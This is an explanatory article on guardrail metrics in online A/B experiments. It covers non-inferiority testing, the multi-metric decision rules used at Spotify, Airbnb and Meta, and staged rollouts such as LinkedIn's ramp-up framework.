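# Guardrail Metrics and Constrained Optimization in Online Experiments

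## Online experiments, target metrics and guardrail metrics

Internet companies run online experiments to test product changes on live users. A random share of users gets the new version, the others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. The target metric is the quantity that a change should raise, such as viewing time or sales. A guardrail metric is a measurement that the change must not worsen by more than a stated amount, however much it improves the target. Common guardrail metrics include revenue, crash rates and the number of visits people make.

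Companies work this way because a team that pursues one metric can easily damage others. The same problem can arise with any optimizer, meaning anything that chooses among options to raise a metric. On some platforms, AI agents now make these choices.

### How a randomized experiment works

The engineers of a video app might expect a new way of ordering the feed to raise viewing time. To test this, their software turns each user's ID into a nearly random number with a hash function, then uses that number to place half the users in a treatment group (new feed) and half in a control group (old feed). In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their handbook on A/B tests, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) say that a user should see the same version on every visit and that one user's group should not help predict another's.

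Random assignment matters because, without it, people who have different experiences usually differ in other ways too. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give the example of Microsoft Office 365, where subscribers who see more crashes and error messages are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users see more crashes and also tend to stay, not because crashes make people stay. Random assignment puts nearly equal numbers of heavy users in both groups, so a difference in viewing time too large for chance is probably due to the feed.

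Each user has two possible viewing times, one under each feed. The average treatment effect is the mean, over all users, of the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so the engineers estimate it from the groups:

effect = mean of treatment group − mean of control group

Suppose each group has 320,000 users, and average daily viewing time is 30.0 minutes in the control group and 30.3 in the treatment group. The estimated effect is 0.3 minutes, or 1 percent. A different random split would have given a slightly different estimate, and the standard error measures how much these estimates vary. For two groups of n users each, it is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much viewing time varies between users. If σ is 40 minutes, the standard error is 40 × √(2/320,000) = 0.1 minutes.

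A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 0.10 to 0.50 minutes. If the engineers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the gain is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The interval accounts only for chance differences between the randomly assigned groups, not for problems such as faulty logging or an effect that fades after a month.

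The number of users limits how small an effect a test can detect. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives a rule of thumb for the size of each group, n = 16σ²/δ², where σ is the metric's standard deviation and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. A test of that size has 80 percent power, which means it has an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result if the true effect is δ. The feed team needs about 284,000 users per group to detect an effect of 0.3 minutes, and four times as many to detect an effect half that size.

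### What makes a good target metric

The video company wants people to still be using the app, and paying for it, years from now. A two-week test can't measure that, so viewing time serves as a proxy metric, a fast measurement that stands in for the long-term outcome. Practitioners call a single agreed score for a whole product the overall evaluation criterion.

Kohavi and Longbotham prefer sessions per user as a target metric, since people tend to come back to a service that works for them. They reject profit because a company can increase its short-term profit by raising prices and then lose customers. The number of queries is a poor target for a search engine because worse results force people to search again, which raises the count.

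The difficulty involves two properties defined in *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018). Directionality means that the metric rises when a change is good for users and falls when it is bad. Sensitivity means that a real effect produces a statistically significant difference. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) measures sensitivity by the share of past experiments in which a metric moved significantly, and reports a trade-off between the two properties. For example, sessions per user has good directionality but needs more users than most metrics to detect an effect, and Kohavi and Longbotham add that running the test for longer does not raise its power. Viewing time moves readily, but an increase is not always good. People may watch longer because the videos suit them, or because they have to sit through more of them to find a good one.

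A proxy can also fail for some users even when it works for most. Viewing time might predict loyalty well among established users but badly among newcomers, who binge for a week and leave. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) scores proxies partly on how often they fail within such segments. In 80 simulated tests on two public datasets, early engagement metrics had a reliability score of 0.80 for advertising and 0.62 for video recommendation. Yet launch decisions based on these metrics matched those of a perfectly informed judge 98.4 percent of the time on average. Launch decisions for the whole user base can therefore appear almost always correct even when the proxy is misleading for some users.

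### Why one number is not enough

"Almost every metric has a blind spot," according to Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, because it reduces the behavior of many users to a single number. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, describes what these blind spots tend to hide, and the feed can illustrate each case. The extra minutes may come out of time that people used to spend elsewhere in the app. An initial gain may be a novelty effect that disappears within weeks. The average may also hide a loss for one group. If established users, who make up 80 percent of the total, gain 0.5 minutes while newcomers lose 0.5, the overall result is still +0.3 minutes.

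In a large company, a change that improves one team's metrics may also harm another team's. InfoQ (2021) reports that Airbnb built its guardrail system to keep teams from launching such changes.

One approach is to combine metrics into a single score. Kohavi and Longbotham call for a single criterion that incorporates the trade-offs essential to an organization's decisions. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), writing from Spotify, object that such a score takes long research and wide agreement, that it may not suit a diverse business, and that experimenters struggle to interpret a complicated formula. They keep the metrics separate and give each a role. In their example, a change should increase minutes of music played, while podcast minutes serve as a guardrail so that music listening doesn't grow simply by displacing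 podcast listening. Separate metrics keep the trade-off visible, but someone still has to decide how large a loss of podcast minutes is acceptable.

Guardrail metrics fall into four broad kinds. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* lists many of the usual ones.

| Kind | Examples | What could go wrong with the new feed |
|---|---|---|
| User experience | Visits per user, support requests, uninstalls | People watch longer but come back less often |
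| Business | Ad revenue, subscriptions | Longer videos leave fewer places for ads |
| Technical health | Crashes, errors, loading time | The new ranking takes longer to compute |
| Checks on the experiment | Sample ratio mismatch, missing data | The logs lose some of the users |

Whether a metric is a target or a guardrail depends on the team. Revenue is a guardrail for the feed team and a target for the team that sells ads. Microsoft advises looking for guardrails among high-level measures such as days active, which are hard to raise in a short test of a mature product but easy to lower. However, sessions per user, a metric of this type, needs unusually large samples, so a real fall in it can be mistaken for noise.

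Unlike the other three kinds, checks on the experiment test whether the comparison is valid. The most important is the check for sample ratio mismatch, a split between the groups that differs from the planned one by more than chance can plausibly explain. Even a split that looks harmless can fail this check. If the feed team had planned an even split but found 320,000 users in one group and 317,000 in the other, the proportions would be 50.2 and 49.8 percent. A chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, gives a probability of about 0.0002 for a gap at least that large. Microsoft's experimentation platform withholds an experiment's results when this probability is below 0.0005.

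Missing users are seldom a random sample. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the news portal MSN in which a team increased the number of rotating cards on a page from 12 to 16 and saw engagement fall. Some users had clicked so much on the longer version that a filter classified them as bots and removed them from the data. Restoring those users turned the fall into a gain. Sample ratio mismatches are common, affecting about 6 percent of Microsoft's tests, and collecting more data does not correct them.

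### The common form

Written out, with every metric arranged so that higher is better, the arrangement is a constrained optimization problem:

choose the option x that maximizes T(x), subject to Gᵢ(x) ≥ Gᵢ(current version) − mᵢ for every guardrail i

Here T is the target metric, the Gs are the guardrail metrics, and mᵢ is the largest loss on guardrail i that the company will accept. The right-hand side is that guardrail's floor. The current version always meets its own floors, so changing nothing is always permitted. But each launch becomes the new current version and resets the floors, so small tolerated losses can add up over successive launches. In practice, experimenters have only estimates of T and G, with standard errors, and they use procedures such as non-inferiority tests to judge whether a metric has stayed above its floor.

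Kohavi and Longbotham describe a case that closely follows this form. A team at Microsoft's Bing wanted to raise revenue per user "without degrading key user engagement metrics", and tried adding extra links to ads. Revenue rose, but user metrics and page loading time got worse, probably because the ads now took up more of the page. The team then reduced the average number of ads per query to offset the extra space. This gave up some revenue, but the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users.

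### A company that ships its winners is an optimizer

Companies run so many experiments that the mathematical description is more than an analogy. At Spotify, more than 300 teams run over 10,000 experiments a year, and about 12 percent succeed, producing roughly 1,200 improvements. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile app's home screen alone. Google ran 16,871 experiments on live search traffic in 2023 and made 4,781 launches, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*.

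A company that ships every winning test is running a search procedure. It tries a variation, keeps it if the target metric rises, and starts again from the result. After a thousand rounds, the product will have drifted toward whatever raises the target, including features no one set out to create. Some of the winners will also be flukes. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if 10 percent of ideas truly work, 22 percent of significant gains are false at the usual thresholds. Launching one of these does nothing for the target and may still do harm elsewhere.

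Guardrails remove some of those steps, but it is hard to tell how many. Rydberg reports that Spotify rolls back 42 percent of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. That figure also includes changes that merely failed to improve their target, so the share stopped by a guardrail alone is lower.

The same structure applies when an algorithm, rather than a product team, makes the choice. A bandit algorithm chooses among a set of options, shifting traffic toward the better ones while it is still learning which they are. A training run adjusts a model's parameters to raise a score. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) considers a ride-hailing platform that must decide where to offer drivers incentives. An algorithm either picks an affordable plan from a fixed list or keeps the status quo, while limiting the probability of a choice that breaches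 the guardrail.

AI agents also fit the description. *A/B Agent* (2026) follows an agent through five successive strategies for raising the value of goods sold on a commercial platform. The first two raised sales by 1.1 and 2.6 percent but lowered four guardrail metrics by an average of 0.4 and 0.3 percent. By the fifth, sales were up 4.8 percent and all four guardrails had risen. In *AgentX* (2026), an agent judges live tests of recommendation systems. A severe drop in a guardrail blocks a change, and a moderate drop sends it to human reviewers. Optimizers differ in how many options they can try and how far those options stray from what a human would propose.

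### Four assumptions

The whole arrangement depends on four assumptions about harm.

Guardrail metrics can limit a harm only if it is measured. Crashes and canceled subscriptions are logged, but a user's regret about spending an evening on the feed usually isn't, so an optimizer can keep causing that regret while meeting every guardrail threshold.

A target metric also has to respond quickly. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend criteria that a company can measure within one or two weeks, which is far better suited to detecting the effects of a slow page than those of a habit that takes a year to form.

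Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes starting a change at 1 percent of traffic and then moving to 5 and 10 percent, because a bad change should then hurt few people before anyone notices. This reasoning holds if each user's experience depends only on that user's own version. But if a new feed leads creators to make different videos, people in the control group will see those videos too. Any harm then spreads beyond the users who have the new feed, and comparing the groups understates it.

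A company also has to be able to undo the changes it tests. Kohavi, Tang and Xu list ease of change as a condition for useful experiments, and contrast recommendation algorithms with flight-control software, where a regulator must approve every change. Engineers can restore last week's feed in minutes, but doing so doesn't bring back the users who left because of this week's.

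## How a guardrail metric decides whether a change ships

If the new video feed appears to lower visits per user by 0.2 percent, the true effect could easily be a small rise or a larger fall. The company needs a rule for turning that uncertain estimate into a decision, and the choice of rule greatly affects which changes ship.

### Two opposite tests

Let θ be the true relative change in a guardrail metric, with negative values meaning harm. Statisticians call the tolerated loss, m, the non-inferiority margin. Experimenters choose between two tests:

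inferiority test: null hypothesis θ ≥ 0, alternative θ < 0

non-inferiority test: null hypothesis θ ≤ −m, alternative θ > −m

The null hypothesis stands unless the data contradict it. The feed therefore counts as harmless under an inferiority test until there is evidence of a loss, but as harmful under a non-inferiority test until there is evidence that any loss is smaller than m.

Spotify's *Guardrail metrics with non-inferiority margins* applies both tests to one result. Purchases per visitor changed by −0.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.7 to 0.3 percent. The change passes the inferiority test because the interval includes zero, so the harm is not significant. It also passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 percent, because the whole interval lies above −1 percent. It would fail with a margin of 0.5 percent, because a loss of 0.6 or 0.7 percent is plausible.

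Sample size affects the two tests in opposite ways. Suppose visits per user have a standard deviation twice their mean, and the feed experiment has one million users in each group. The standard error of the relative change is then 2 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 0.28 percent. The feed team sets a margin of 0.5 percent and tests at the 5 percent level. Only one direction matters, so the test uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. The feed passes if its estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is above −0.5 percent, so the estimate must be above about −0.03 percent. If the feed has no effect on visits, the estimate is as likely to fall below zero as above it, and the feed passes only about 55 percent of the time.

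The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes, along with the chance that a feed that truly reduces visits by 0.5 percent passes an inferiority test.

| Users per group | Standard error | Harmful feed passes the inferiority test | Harmless feed passes the non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.89% | 86% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 45% | 55% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.20% | 20% | 80% |
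| 4,000,000 | 0.14% | 3% | 97% |

Inferiority and non-inferiority tests each fix one error rate, while the other depends on the sample size. At any sample size, an inferiority test passes 95 percent of harmless changes, and a non-inferiority test passes only 5 percent of changes that worsen the guardrail metric by the full margin. A team that wants to launch is therefore better off running a small, noisy experiment under an inferiority test and a large one under a non-inferiority test.

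The Meta paper *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the common practice of approving a change whenever its confidence interval contains zero. It adds that the practice is too strict when data are plentiful. With ten million users per group, an inferiority test would flag a true loss of 0.2 percent 72 percent of the time, even though the feed team had said it could accept a loss of that size.

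Teams still use inferiority tests because they are easy to plan: they need no margin and don't increase the number of users required. In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg reports that teams at Spotify commonly start with inferiority tests and that almost all switch to non-inferiority tests within a year. Schultzberg thinks most of the benefit of non-inferiority tests comes from having to set the margin, because a team must then state how much of one metric it would give up for another.

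Spotify advises teams choosing a margin to consider both the loss the business can accept and the loss their traffic can detect. The acceptable loss can be much smaller than the detectable one. If the feed team could accept a loss of only 0.1 percent of visits, it would need about 50 million users per group for 80 percent power. Few experiments are that large, so teams are often tempted to choose the margin their traffic allows and call it acceptable.

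### Spotify's rule for several metrics

Most experiments have several guardrails, and the company needs one decision. The rule that Schultzberg and colleagues describe sorts metrics into four types and ships a change only if all four conditions hold:

- At least one success metric (Spotify's name for a target metric) rises significantly.
- Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
- No metric shows a significant fall in an inferiority test. This applies to the success and guardrail metrics and to some extra "deterioration" metrics, such as the share of users with a crash.
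- No quality check fails. These checks include sample ratio mismatch and differences between the groups that existed before the change.

Running many tests usually requires a correction. If a gain in any one of five success metrics is enough to ship, and each metric has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, a change with no effect has a 23 percent chance of showing at least one gain. Spotify therefore divides the 5 percent by the number of success metrics.

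Guardrails need no such correction, because a change has to pass all of them. Suppose the feed reduces visits by the full 0.5 percent. It can ship only if the test on visits wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Adding guardrails for crashes and revenue can't raise that chance, because they only add ways to stop the feed. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of an experiment with two success metrics and ten guardrails. Correcting for the success metrics alone leaves a significance level of 0.025 for each. Correcting for all twelve metrics would cut it to about 0.004 and make real improvements much harder to detect.

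Schultzberg's argument is weak where it counts a launch as correct whenever the success metric has truly improved, even if a guardrail has passed by mistake, because guardrails are meant to stop changes that improve the success metric while damaging another. The conclusion still holds because such a change must also pass the test on the metric it damages. The exemption from correction covers only the decision to ship. A fall in any one metric can lead to a decision to abort the experiment, so that decision needs a correction across all of them.

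The cost of many guardrails is that they block good changes. If five independent guardrails each have 80 percent power, a harmless change passes all five only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). With ten guardrails the figure is 11 percent. To prevent this, Spotify plans each test with a lower false-negative rate. If β is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good change and there are G guardrails, each test gets

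β / (G + 1)

The extra 1 stands for the success condition. With five guardrails and β = 20 percent, each of the six conditions may fail up to 3.3 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one fails can't exceed 20 percent, however the metrics are related. The feed team would need about 3.9 million users per group instead of 2 million, or it could keep the 2 million and widen the margin from 0.5 to 0.7 percent.

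Inferiority tests and quality checks can also block a good change by raising a false alarm. If α₋ is the total false-alarm rate allowed for them, the corrected rate becomes (β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1)). An α₋ of 1 percent only lowers the rate from 3.3 percent to 3.2 percent. If α₋ were as large as β, false alarms alone could block a good change as often as β allows, and no number of users could guarantee the planned power.

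Schultzberg and colleagues checked the rule in simulations with five success metrics, five guardrails, two deterioration metrics and two quality checks, running each setting 100,000 times. When all the metrics were independent, a good change shipped only 26 percent of the time under an uncorrected design. Correcting the significance level alone raised this to 32 percent, and correcting the false-negative rate as well raised it to 86 percent.

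The uncorrected design seemed safe because it shipped only 4.7 percent of useless changes, but this was partly luck. At least one success metric showed a false gain 23 percent of the time, and the guardrails blocked most of those changes only because they were underpowered. When the metrics were correlated differently, the same design shipped 11 percent of useless changes, compared with 4.5 percent under the full correction.

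Strongly correlated guardrails tend to pass or fail together, so they block fewer good changes. This helps little at Spotify, where Schultzberg found a median correlation of about zero between metrics, and a mean of 0.09, in 398 experiments with several treatment groups. The median experiment in a larger set of 1,296 had four guardrails. At 80 percent power each, four independent guardrails would all pass a harmless change only 41 percent of the time.

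Awkwardly, Spotify's rule allows one metric to pass its non-inferiority test and fail its inferiority test. Suppose a very large experiment puts the change in visits at −0.3 percent, with a standard error of 0.1. Visits have clearly fallen, though clearly by less than the 0.5 percent margin, and the rule recommends against shipping. Schultzberg and colleagues defend the inferiority test as protection against margins that are larger than necessary, since experimenters set their own. But in a large experiment, the test can also block a change over a 0.3 percent loss when the team has openly decided to accept 0.5 percent, so the stated margin isn't the real tolerance.

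The inferiority tests also lose power because Spotify divides their total false-alarm rate among all the metrics and checks. The simulation has 14 tests and a total rate of 5 percent, so each test has a significance level of about 0.4 percent. With one million users per group, a test at that level would detect a 0.5 percent loss of visits only 18 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a test at the full 5 percent level. For metrics without a margin, these tests therefore mainly catch large regressions.

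### Airbnb's three checks

Airbnb uses a rule that needs fewer users. InfoQ's *Airbnb*, a 2021 trade-press report, describes three checks, any of which can send an experiment for review.

The impact check fails if the estimated loss on a metric exceeds a threshold t. The power check fails if the standard error is too large compared with t, for example more than 0.8t, so a team can't pass by collecting little data. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, a third check escalates any statistically significant loss, however small.

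With a threshold of 0.5 percent, the feed experiment would need a standard error below 0.4 percent, or about 500,000 users per group. That is a quarter of what the non-inferiority test needs for 80 percent power. At that size, a harmless feed passes Airbnb's impact check 89 percent of the time. But a feed that worsens the guardrail metric by exactly 0.5 percent also passes half the time, because the check compares the estimate with the threshold without allowing for the estimate's error. In the non-inferiority test, a change at the margin has only a 5 percent chance of passing.

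Airbnb can also raise t when an experiment covers a smaller share of users, so that small experiments don't have to run much longer than large ones. This avoids delaying development, but it permits a larger percentage loss among the affected users.

According to InfoQ, the system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers eventually stopped only about five of them. The other 20 or so may have been false alarms or real losses that reviewers judged worth accepting. Better statistics would reduce the false alarms, but whether to accept a real loss is a decision about priorities.

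### Measuring the expected loss

All of these tests pass or fail a change without estimating how much harm a launch is likely to do. Alcain and colleagues propose a measure that estimates this harm. They designed it for neutral launches, such as moving to new software infrastructure, which aren't supposed to improve any user metric. Non-inferiority tests often need more users than these projects can get, so many teams instead check whether the interval contains zero.

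Their measure, the expected Bayesian loss, is the average harm from launching, given the data. A fall of 1 percent counts as a loss of 1 percent, and any rise counts as zero:

expected loss = E[max(0, −θ)] = (probability of harm) × (average size of the harm if there is any)

To calculate it, they start by treating all effect sizes as equally plausible before the experiment. Afterwards, the true effect θ follows a normal distribution centered on the estimate d, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error s. The expected loss is the average of −θ over the negative part of that distribution. Writing θ as d + sz, where z is a standard normal variable, makes harm the region where z < −d/s, and the average splits into two parts:

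−d × P(z < −d/s) − s × (integral of zφ(z) up to −d/s)

Here φ is the standard normal density. The derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral equals −φ(d/s). This gives a formula that any platform can compute from the estimate and standard error it already reports:

expected loss = s φ(d/s) − d Φ(−d/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability.

Meta's proposed policy blocks a launch if the expected loss exceeds 1 percent (100 basis points), sends it to review between 0.3 and 1 percent, and otherwise lets it go ahead. Two results that look alike under the interval rule come out very differently:

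| | Estimate −0.2%, standard error 0.2% | Estimate −1%, standard error 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | −0.59% to 0.19% | −2.96% to 0.96% |
| Interval contains zero | Yes, launch | Yes, launch |
| Probability of harm | 84% | 84% |
| Expected loss | 0.22% | 1.08% |
| Meta's policy | Launch | Block |

For the first result, d/s is −1, so the formula gives 0.2 × 0.242 + 0.2 × 0.841, or about 0.22 percent. The second result has the same ratio, but d, s and the formula's output are all five times as large. A rule based only on the probability of harm would treat both results the same, and if it blocked any change with a probability above 80 percent, it would block both.

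Noise now counts against a launch. When the estimate is exactly zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error, so the change goes to review once the standard error passes 0.75 percent and is blocked at about 2.5 percent.

The policy is still much more lenient than a non-inferiority test. If a launch truly worsens the guardrail metric by 1 percent and the standard error is also 1 percent, the paper's formulas imply that the policy would block it 54 percent of the time, send it to review 35 percent of the time and approve it outright 11 percent of the time. A non-inferiority test with a 1 percent margin would pass it 5 percent of the time. The benefit of the more lenient policy is that it blocks fewer harmless launches. At the same precision, it blocks 18 percent of them and sends another 40 percent to review, while the non-inferiority test would fail about 74 percent.

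Alcain and colleagues tested the measure on 17 past experiments, of which expert committees had launched 14 and blocked three. The 1 percent threshold matched all 17 decisions, but the researchers had chosen it to fit those experiments. When they left out one experiment at a time and set the threshold using the rest, it matched all 14 launches and two of the three blocks.

This evidence is weak because there were only three blocked launches, and the test measured agreement with committees, whose decisions may have been wrong. A rule based on the probability of harm did equally well. The two measures diverge only when some experiments are much noisier than others, and the standard errors in this group differed by less than a factor of two. The 17 experiments therefore add very little to the case for expected loss, which depends on the mathematics and is sound if the normal approximation holds.

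A low expected loss is also a poor reason to ship an ordinary feature. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) reports simulations in which 70 percent of changes had no effect. A rule of stopping once the expected loss was small enough shipped about half of all the changes, including most of those with no effect. A neutral launch has some other benefit to justify it, such as lower running costs, but a new feature normally has to improve a metric.

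### Vetoes and weights

Suppose a very large experiment shows that the new feed raises viewing time by 3 percent and lowers visits by 0.6 percent, with little uncertainty about either. Under a veto rule with a 0.5 percent margin, the feed fails however much it raises viewing time. Under a weighted rule, whether it ships depends on how the company values the two metrics. If 1 percent of visits is worth as much as 4 percent of viewing time, the feed scores 3 − 4 × 0.6 = +0.6 and ships.

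*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes a weighted rule for Amazon's supply chain, where a policy that raises revenue may also require more investment. Stakeholders specify how much of one metric they would trade for another, along with the costs of launching and of rolling back. Software combines these with the estimated effects and recommends the action with the lower expected loss. Amazon's teams had struggled to agree on what to do when metrics moved in different directions, and fixed weights at least make these decisions consistent.

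Ng and Imbens suggest that a team can create a guardrail within this system by giving one metric a very large weight, but this only approximates a veto. If the feed team raises the weight on visits from 4 to 40, a 3 percent gain in viewing time can no longer offset a 0.6 percent loss of visits, but it can still offset a 0.07 percent loss, and a larger gain can offset a larger loss. A 0.1 percent rise in visits, which could easily be noise, would also offset a 4 percent fall in viewing time, whereas under a veto rule a gain on a guardrail doesn't count in a change's favor.

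A simple weighted sum also takes little account of risk, because it depends on the expected effect on each metric. An estimated loss of 0.2 percent counts the same whether the estimate is precise or very uncertain. Ng and Imbens reduce this problem by using past experiments to pull noisy estimates toward typical values. The expected Bayesian loss addresses risk more directly, because gains can't cancel out possible losses on the same metric.

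Vetoes have a different weakness. They ignore a loss just inside the margin but block a change for a loss just outside it, however large the benefits. This is easiest to defend where the margin marks a real limit, such as an error rate at which the service becomes unusable. Alcain and colleagues similarly suggest judging a launch by its single worst metric when the metrics are non-negotiable, such as server errors and response time, and by a weighted sum of expected losses otherwise. *AgentX* also favors composite measures of trade-offs between metrics over vetoes on single indicators.

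Companies can use old experiments to compare such rules. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) did this with 123 past Netflix tests in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. For each rule, they estimated how much the company's main long-term metric would have risen if that rule had decided every test. Picking a winner and measuring its gain with the same data would exaggerate the gain, because some winners are picked partly by luck. So they divided each test's users into parts, picked the winner with most of the data and measured its effect in the part held back.

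A rule using a new proxy metric, a weighted combination of several others, would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33 percent. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual significance threshold, but Netflix adopted the rule because the potential gain was large and switching would take little effort.

A company could use the same method to estimate how much gain in its main metric it loses by using a guardrail. It would decide its old experiments again with and without the veto and compare the total gain. Dropping guardrails on that basis alone would be risky, though, because the comparison leaves out any benefit the main metric doesn't capture. Chou and colleagues note that some guardrails, such as crashes and customer service contacts, matter for reasons other than their link to the main metric.

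### Who can make an exception

In practice, teams usually discuss a failed guardrail before deciding whether to ship the change. Spotify's platform requires guardrails on every experiment, some shared by the whole company and others specific to the part of the app under test. But Rydberg calls it "a judgment call" whether to roll back a feature that improves its target but fails a guardrail. Making that call involves investigating how large the loss is, whether it lasts and whether the guardrail really reflects value to users. Schultzberg and colleagues describe the output of Spotify's rule as a recommendation, and accept that it won't fit decisions that depend on factors outside the experiment.

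The companies differ in who takes part in that discussion. Rydberg describes guardrails as giving the team behind a feature what it needs to make an informed decision. At Airbnb, the teams whose metrics would suffer join the review, along with other stakeholders. Under Meta's proposal, a central board sets the tolerated loss and the blocking threshold in advance. Reviewers then weigh the benefits of launches in the middle band, and a team blocked because its data are too noisy has to collect more.

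Airbnb's and Meta's arrangements are better than leaving the choice to the feature's own team, which has spent weeks on the work and can point to a rising target metric. Rydberg advises defining guardrails before the experiment starts for the same reason, since a team that has seen its results can explain away any regression.

A team can still get around a guardrail it committed to in advance. If it sets its own margin, it can choose a generous one, in effect granting itself an exception before the experiment begins. It can also keep testing variants until one passes. If ten variants of the feed each worsen the guardrail metric by the full margin, and each gets its own independent non-inferiority test, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass. Alcain and colleagues call this the "safe" winner's curse and suggest counteracting it by adjusting estimates toward the results of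 past launches.

The simplest way to handle a metric that is hard to test is to leave it out of the guardrails. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to name some metrics as guardrails because a proper test would need too many users. Decision makers may still look at those metrics when the results come in, but without a margin, a planned sample size or a known error rate.

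## Releasing a change in stages

A guardrail test needs data from real users, and the change can harm them while the data come in. Companies limit this damage with a ramp-up, in which they give the change to a small share of users, check the metrics, and raise the share in steps. However, a test on a small group can detect only large harms.

### What each step is for

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that LinkedIn's engineers used to choose their own release schedules, and used over 300 different ones in 2015. The average experiment went through four steps of about six days each, so a launch took almost a month. Teams waited about as long when 5 percent of users had the change as when 50 percent did. LinkedIn replaced this practice with a framework named for speed, quality and risk, which gives each phase a separate purpose.

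The steps below 50 percent limit the damage from a bad change. Teams should move through them as soon as the risk looks small, without waiting for significant results. Teams use the 50 percent step to measure the change's effect. It lasts at least a week because heavy users are overrepresented in a one-day test and reactions to a redesign often fade. Some teams then pause briefly at, say, 75 percent to check that the servers can handle peak load. A few keep perhaps 5 percent of users on the old version for over a month, as a holdout, to see whether the effect lasts. Xu and colleagues advise against holdouts without a clear question to answer, because people learned nothing from most of them.

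Measurement is most precise at 50 percent because, if a share q of users gets the change and the rest serve as the control group, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to

1 / (q(1 − q))

This is 11.1 at a 10 percent share and 4 at 50 percent, so moving from 10 to 50 percent cuts the standard error by 40 percent.

Running a test longer helps much less than giving the change to more users. For almost all of LinkedIn's metrics, one week at 10 percent of users is likelier to give a significant result than two weeks at 5 percent, though most people in a poll at the company thought the opposite. The longer test gains little because the second week mostly brings back the same people. Suppose everyone visits daily and each person's behavior on any two days has a correlation of 0.5. A second week then cuts the standard error by only 3 percent, while doubling the share of users from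 5 to 10 percent cuts it by 27 percent. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) finds the same pattern at YouTube, where confidence intervals narrow at the usual rate only if different users enter the test each day.

### A worked schedule

Suppose the video app has four million users, all of whom visit every week, and the feed team spends a week at each step. As before, the standard deviation of visits per user is twice the mean. In a normal week, 1 percent of users have a crash. The table shows the smallest harm that a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect with 80 percent power.

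| Share with the new feed | Users exposed | Smallest detectable fall in visits | Smallest detectable rise in users with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 | 2.5% | From 1% to 1.12% |
| 10% | 400,000 | 0.8% | From 1% to 1.04% |
| 50% | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | From 1% to 1.02% |
| 100% | 4,000,000 | None, as no control group is left | None |

The 1 percent step works well for crashes. If a bug crashes the app for one in 20 people who get the new feed, it affects about 2,000 users before the team stops it, compared with 200,000 after a full release. But a feed that lowers visits by 1 percent has only about a 26 percent chance of setting off an alarm at this step. The team will probably notice that loss at the 10 percent step, after exposing 400,000 people, and a loss of 0.5 percent is likely to go unnoticed until two million people have the feed. Keeping a 5 percent holdout after the launch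 would let the team keep comparing people with and without the feed, but in one week it could detect only a loss of 1.1 percent or more.

Testing a change at a small share for a long time can also do more harm than testing it at a large share for a short time. Xu and colleagues consider a change that lowers revenue by 1 percent, which LinkedIn could not detect at a 10 percent share even in two weeks. Those two weeks would cost 0.10 × 14 × 1 percent, or 1.4 percent of a day's revenue. Two days at a 50 percent share would cost 1 percent of a day's revenue and would be enough to detect the loss.

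### LinkedIn's rule for moving up

Xu and colleagues define the risk of moving to a share q as

R(q) = |δ| × r × q

where δ is the relative change in a metric among affected users and r is the share of traffic that the change affects. When r or q is very small, the formula uses a fixed minimum instead, so that a terrible change still counts as risky if it reaches few people. Gains count as well as losses because LinkedIn has often seen a rising metric turn out to be bad news.

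The people responsible for each metric set a tolerance, τ, the most they would let one experiment worsen the metric overall for a day. Suppose τ is 0.2 percent for visits, and the new feed affects everyone who gets it and lowers their visits by 1 percent. At a 10 percent share, the risk is 0.1 percent, which is within the tolerance. At 25 percent, it is 0.25 percent, so the feed must stay at 10 percent.

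Nobody knows the true δ, so software weighs two hypotheses for each possible share (1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent): that the risk is within the tolerance, and that it exceeds it. For each hypothesis, the software finds the effect size that best fits the data and multiplies its likelihood by a prior probability. A change to infrastructure, for example, starts with a strong presumption of safety. The software then scales the two results to add up to 100 percent, and each day it follows these rules:

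- If "exceeds the tolerance" scores above 99 percent for every share, stop the ramp-up.
- If "within the tolerance" scores above 83 percent for some share, move to the largest such share.
- Otherwise, wait another day. After seven days without a decision, move up.

These thresholds limit the chance of stopping a safe change to 1 percent and the chance of advancing a risky one to 20 percent. LinkedIn accepts the higher figure because it can identify bad experiments quickly. But the seven-day default weakens the 20 percent limit, because a harmful change also advances if its metrics are too noisy to support a decision.

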